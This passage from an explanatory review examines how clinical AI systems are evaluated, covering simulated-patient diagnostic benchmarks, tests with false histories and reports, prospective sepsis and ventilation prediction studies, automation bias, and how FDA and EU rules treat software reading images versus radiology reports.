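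A patient's record usually gains several things between two moments in a real emergency visit, so comparing a model's performance at those moments does not automatically isolate the value of the report. The invented patient's record gains blood results, an image and a report between 14:50 and 16:25, and any of them could explain an improvement. To measure the report's contribution, researchers would have to add it separately, with the blood results already present.

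The official answer to a case should also fit the stage of care at which the model is tested. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent on VivaBench, 990 cases adapted from published reports, where Qwen-3.5 scored 72.2%. Physicians then examined ten errors that the model made consistently. In several, the model had named the urgent problem at arrival, while the official answer depended on later tests. For example, it answered "acute pericarditis" (inflammation of the sac around the heart), but the official answer was tuberculosis, which doctors confirmed only later.

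This is the reverse of leakage, because the correct answer includes later information that the model wasn't given, so a reasonable first diagnosis scores poorly. But some of the ten errors were real. In one, a patient had high calcium caused by an overactive parathyroid gland, and the model diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can also raise calcium. The reviewers thought it had accepted a familiar explanation before considering the evidence that would have ruled it out.

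### False histories

A model that combines sources should notice when they disagree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues deleted the main complaint and the history from the instructions to the simulated patient. The language model playing the patient then invented symptoms. The examination findings, laboratory results and radiology reports remained accurate and available on request.

The false history reduced accuracy on the 551 cases from 90.6% to 70.2%, turning 123 correct diagnoses into wrong ones and 11 wrong ones into correct ones. A history can lead the model to misjudge a result, or to request the wrong tests and never see the decisive one. The published comparison does not separate these errors, although their remedies differ. A model that misjudges results needs better reasoning, while a standard set of tests for every patient might help one that requests the wrong scan.

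Even without any true history, the model diagnosed 70.2% of cases correctly, whereas always answering "appendicitis" would have scored 27%. The test results and reports were therefore enough for most of its correct diagnoses on these patients. This fits the suspicion that the scores depend heavily on findings that clinicians had already interpreted.

The model did not reliably signal the conflict. Its answers became less consistent across five runs of the same case, but in pneumonia it sounded more certain while its accuracy fell. The loss of consistency may not mean that the model detected a contradiction, because the simulated patient may have invented a different story in each run, giving the model different evidence.

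Ferber and colleagues gave MIRA a milder test, in which the simulated patient had six attitudes or difficulties, including being convinced of perfect health or of having cancer, severe anxiety and a language barrier. They found no drop in diagnostic performance across 480 runs.

The two results are compatible. In the MIRA test the patient held a mistaken opinion or described the symptoms badly, but the underlying information was true, whereas the other test used false information. A model can learn to discount a patient's theory about the illness more easily than a false report of where the pain is. The systems also ran on different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

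Real patients sometimes conceal facts. In one VivaBench case, the patient had secretly taken a drug that caused episodes of weakness, and the model diagnosed a thyroid disorder that causes similar episodes. Physicians who reviewed the case thought that many doctors would also have missed the deception. A doctor seeing the patient in person, however, could also observe the patient's manner.

### Wrong reports

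A mistaken radiology report may be more dangerous than a mistaken history, because a text-only model has no image to check it against. The false-history experiments did not alter the reports. In the nearest test, Restrepo and colleagues swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and GPT-5 usually followed the text even though it also had the X-ray.

Earlier conclusions stored in the record can also cause errors. Zeng and Zhang's experiment with altered risk estimates showed how strongly such a conclusion can influence a model's next answer. Hospital notes contain many such conclusions, some copied from earlier notes, written when less was known.

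Some evidence suggests that a model can make a correct diagnosis despite a normal radiology report when the rest of the record is strong. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with the classic symptoms of early appendicitis but a normal CT. The model correctly diagnosed appendicitis, and its confidence was lower than usual, as a careful doctor's might be. The researchers chose this single case because it combined a correct answer with low confidence, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

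A finding that the radiologist missed is harder to recover. Suppose the radiologist had overlooked the patch in the invented patient's right lung and reported only fluid from heart failure. The model would then be given a fever, a high white cell count, a high BNP and a report that seemed to explain the breathlessness. It could still point out that heart failure doesn't explain the fever and recommend a second look at the X-ray. But a model that relied on the report would have a plausible and seemingly complete explanation that left out the pneumonia.

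## Studies on current patients: prospective tests, trials and systems in use

The simulated cases came from hospital stays that had already ended. A prospective study runs a model on patients who are still in hospital, with only the data that exist at that moment. This prevents much of the leakage in stored records, because nobody has yet written the discharge summary or assigned the codes. In some prospective studies the software runs in silent mode, storing its predictions without showing them to clinicians.

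### Predicting ventilation in San Diego

Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, tested whether chest X-rays help predict which intensive care patients will go on a ventilator within 24 hours. They combined patient records with X-ray images rather than radiology reports, and predicted a treatment decision rather than a diagnosis.

Lu and Nemati started with Vent.io, an existing model that updates its prediction every hour from vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and long-term illnesses. The combined model adds the patient's latest X-ray and keeps using it until a newer one arrives. If a patient has no X-ray from intensive care, the model can use one that another department took in the previous 72 hours. They excluded data with no matching X-ray.

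The model summarises the record and the image as two lists of numbers and mixes them with a weight, g, between 0 and 1:

combined summary = (1 − g) × record summary + g × image summary

The network calculates g separately for each prediction. If g is 0.2, the record supplies 80% of the mix and the image 20%.

Lu and Nemati developed the combined model on 17,167 intensive care stays from 2016 to 2023. They evaluated it in two San Diego units between October 2024 and May 2025, using two networks, REMEDIS and MedInsight, to summarise the images. They also collected 247 physician assessments of whether a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and in 14 of these cases the patient did need one.

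| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Ventilated cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | None (yes-or-no answers) | 21% | 96% | 25% | 3 of 14 | 9 of 233 |
| Record (Vent.io) | 0.752 | 74% | 37% | 14% | 17 of 23 | 105 of 166 |
| Record and X-ray (REMEDIS) | 0.860 | 39% | 83% | 24% | 9 of 23 | 28 of 166 |
| Record and X-ray (MedInsight) | 0.858 | 30% | 91% | 32% | 7 of 23 | 15 of 166 |

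The paper gives counts only for the physicians. The models' counts are reconstructed from the published percentages, which fit 23 ventilated cases and 166 others but can't come from the physicians' 14 ventilated cases. The physicians and the models were therefore apparently not assessed on the same cases. The models' cases can't simply be the physicians' cases that had an X-ray, because they include more ventilated ones. An appendix describes the evaluation as "encounter-level", meaning one result per hospital stay, which should have given 14 ventilated cases. The models may have made predictions for some patients at several times, which would make the results less certain than if they came from 189 separate patients.

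The mismatch affects the comparison with physicians. REMEDIS and the physicians have almost the same positive predictive value, but 12% of the models' cases ended in ventilation, compared with 6% of the physicians' cases. If the rate had been 6% for REMEDIS too, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would have been about 12%, half the physicians' figure. The physicians' sensitivity is also very uncertain, because 3 out of 14 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 5% to 51%.

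Lu and Nemati set each model's alarm threshold on earlier patients to give a sensitivity of about 60%, then kept it fixed. On the new patients, sensitivity was 74% for the model using the record alone, and 39% and 30% for the combined models. One possible cause is a change in how common ventilation was.

Lu and Nemati conclude that the X-ray improved specificity and positive predictive value. Raising Vent.io's threshold would also have improved its specificity, and probably its positive predictive value, without any X-ray. The AUROC is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

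Even the AUROC gain of 0.108 may overstate the value of the X-ray. The combined model started from Vent.io's settings and then trained further on the San Diego data, and the paper doesn't say that the record-only model in the main comparison had the same extra training. An appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which all the models learned from the same group of patients:

| Model trained on the same patients | AUROC |
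|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.711 |
| Record alone | 0.757 |
| Record and X-ray, older fusion method | 0.776 |
| Record and X-ray, weighted by g | 0.833 |

In this test, the gain over using the record alone is 0.076, or only 0.019 with the older fusion method. The paper's main text calls the test retrospective, but the caption to its results calls it prospective.

The small number of ventilated cases adds further uncertainty. With 23 ventilated cases and 166 others, a standard formula gives margins of error of about 0.10 for the combined model's AUROC and 0.12 for Vent.io's. The difference between the two AUROCs is somewhat more certain than those margins suggest, because both models apparently scored the same cases. The study is reasonable evidence that adding X-ray images to the record improves prediction in these units, but weak evidence of how much.

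### A sepsis system that read radiology reports

An earlier San Diego study, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), did include radiology reports. It tested COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis in emergency departments. COMPOSER-LLM adds a language model to COMPOSER, a neural network that calculates an hourly sepsis risk score from the structured record.

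A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alarm without using the language model, and a score below 0.5 triggers no alarm. For scores in between, the system searches the patient's notes, which can include emergency doctors' notes, progress notes and imaging reports, for the passages most relevant to each of a list of signs, such as fever, high lactate or shadows in both lungs on a chest X-ray. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, then outputs yes or no for each sign. It does this three times, and the system uses the majority answer.

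A calculator based on Bayes' rule then ranks 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

Because the calculator reduces each sign to a single yes or no, it counts an X-ray finding only once even if three notes repeat it. But it multiplies the likelihoods of different signs as if they were independent, so it can still double-count related ones, such as breathlessness and low blood oxygen.

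Shashikumar and colleagues ran the system silently in two emergency departments from May 1 to June 15, 2024. They analysed 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

| Measure | Structured record alone | Record and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit filled with patients like those in the study, using the notes would cut false alarms from about 16 a day to about four. An ordinary unit would have fewer false alarms, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at least once. That restriction also inflates the sensitivity of both versions, since it excludes any patients with sepsis whose score stayed low.

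The rule for counting alarms makes the improvement look larger than it is. For a patient with sepsis, an alarm counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Suppose severe sepsis ranks third for two patients and only one of them has it. Under this rule, that counts as one correct alarm and no false ones, although a nurse would have received two alarms.

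Some of the improvement may also come from doctors' own suspicions. In the uncertain range, the system raises an alarm only if the notes contain a suspicion of bacterial infection, which a doctor may have written there explicitly. The study's definition of sepsis also depends on doctors' suspicions, because it requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The system made no predictions for patients who had already received antibiotics, which removes the most obvious clue, but the notes could still include a doctor's suspicion.

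Two physicians from the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the alarms would be useful even for patients without sepsis. But if the treating doctor already suspected an infection, the alarm would have added little information.

The results don't show how much the radiology reports contributed, because the system used them together with all the other notes. Measuring their contribution would require running the system again without them.

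### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented warning system in everyday use is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. It uses data from the record and is not known to combine them with radiology reports, but a system that did would face the same problems with timing, thresholds and false alarms.

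Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic got different results because it defined sepsis by billing codes.

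Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reported the lowest figure in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and changed only which predictions they counted.

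| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. At least one came before the formal onset of sepsis in 85% of the stays with sepsis, so most predictions made shortly before onset came after a doctor had acted. The AUROC varied with the sign used, from 0.53 for predictions before a blood culture order to 0.61 for those before fluids. Some of the fall in AUROC could also be because earlier predictions have fewer measurements to work with.

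An Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had studied its sepsis model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The model could improve outcomes despite its low accuracy before treatment, because an alarm could still speed up care that a doctor had only begun to consider.

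Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before doctors' first relevant order | Score that finds 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
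|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better on both measures. The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis onset in the same health systems.

The model's thresholds still don't transfer between hospitals. A patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory if both aimed to find 60% of cases. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

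False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues also found that sepsis followed within 12 hours for only one in 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate.

The alarms may have influenced the results. The study's definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model's prediction appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether patients did better.

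By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What happens when clinicians see the output

A silent test can't show how clinicians would respond to warnings. They might ignore a correct warning because so many others were false, or follow a wrong one. The physicians in Lu and Nemati's study had a median confidence of 8 out of 10 even though they missed 11 of the 14 ventilated patients. A warning would have contradicted some confident doctors, who might not have changed their minds.

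The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, in its guidance for software developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A clinician can follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission). The FDA considers the risk higher in urgent situations, when there is less time to consider other information.

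If the invented patient's radiologist had missed the patch in her lung, a doctor who relied on a system that read the report might make an error of omission by not giving an antibiotic. The doctor might also take the system's answer as a second opinion, even though it only repeated the radiologist's mistake.

A false sepsis alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics. At Michigan, 87% of the patients flagged by the second version of Epic's model at the 60% threshold did not develop sepsis. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Shashikumar and colleagues measured how often alarms led to unnecessary treatment.

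A warning can also come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the standard definition. A system that warns four hours before formal onset, as COMPOSER-LLM aims to do, could therefore still warn three hours after a careful doctor would have started treatment. Doctors treating patients may be slower than the survey participants, who were given the relevant facts. In the Epic study, the new version's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first relevant order.

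Some evidence suggests that warnings based on the record alone can help. After San Diego introduced COMPOSER without the language model, in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by a relative 17%, according to earlier work cited by Shashikumar and colleagues. The system was part of a wider effort to improve care, so other changes could explain some of the fall.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a warning from other changes. Wong and colleagues cite one from 2022 that tested a sepsis warning intended to speed up antibiotics, sent to emergency department staff and pharmacists. But comparing care with and without a warning can't show whether radiology reports make the warning better. To test that, a trial would have to give both groups of clinicians a warning but use the reports in only one group's. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

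### How regulators treat images and reports

US law treats software that analyses a scan differently from software that works from the radiologist's report. The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, explains four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns of repeated measurements.
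2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as a radiology report or a single blood result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses an X-ray fails the first of the FDA's four conditions for avoiding device regulation, so it is a device however well it explains its results. Software that works from the radiology report can avoid device regulation, but only if it meets all four conditions.

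| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a suspected nodule on a scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Uses age, sex and a report of weak bones to list follow-up options | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | It offers options based on medical information |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with one recommended diagnosis | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate | A professional reviews and finalises the draft |
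| Uses a radiologist's findings and admission data to decide on transfer to a stroke centre | Device | It gives an urgent directive |
| Uses a mammography report and the record to list follow-up options, without adequately explaining its inputs or reasoning | Device | The doctor can't check the basis |
| Uses the record to raise a sepsis alarm | Device | It supports an urgent decision |

By these standards, COMPOSER-LLM would be a device because it raises sepsis alarms, even though it uses reports rather than images. Lu and Nemati's model would also be a device for several reasons, including its use of images and its prediction for the next 24 hours. A system that listed possible diagnoses for the invented patient at 16:25 is harder to classify. It could meet the conditions if the doctor had time to check its reasoning, but probably not if it were meant to guide an urgent decision about antibiotics.

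The FDA's position on single recommendations is new. Bill Lotter, a researcher at Harvard Medical School quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, sees two of the permitted uses as a reversal of the FDA's 2022 guidance but expects little effect on software that analyses images. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says that the change is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. It also notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Developers of diagnostic software therefore have to decide when the alternatives are unlikely enough for the software to name only one disease.

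The two routes also require different evidence. Software outside the definition of a device doesn't need the FDA's permission before sale. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's inputs, the patients whose data they used and the results of their validation studies. The software should also alert the doctor when expected information is missing. A system that combines sources could show, for example, that a patient's radiology report is not yet available.

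The evidence required for a device depends on its risk and on whether a similar product already exists. In the common 510(k) process, a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, often without a randomised trial. High-risk devices usually need stronger clinical evidence. Neither route generally requires a developer to show how much each source of data contributes.

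The FDA-authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore illustrates the kind of evidence available. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in external validation. The tool sorts patients into four risk groups, with likelihood ratios from 0.1 in the lowest to 8.3 in the highest. If a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis before the test, a result in the highest group raises it to about 48%, and one in the lowest group reduces it to about 1%. These figures could help a doctor decide, but they don't show whether patients do better when doctors use the tool.

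The European Union does not make the same distinction between images and reports. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that analyses a patient's data to inform diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, whether it uses text or images, and usually needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk. It requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.
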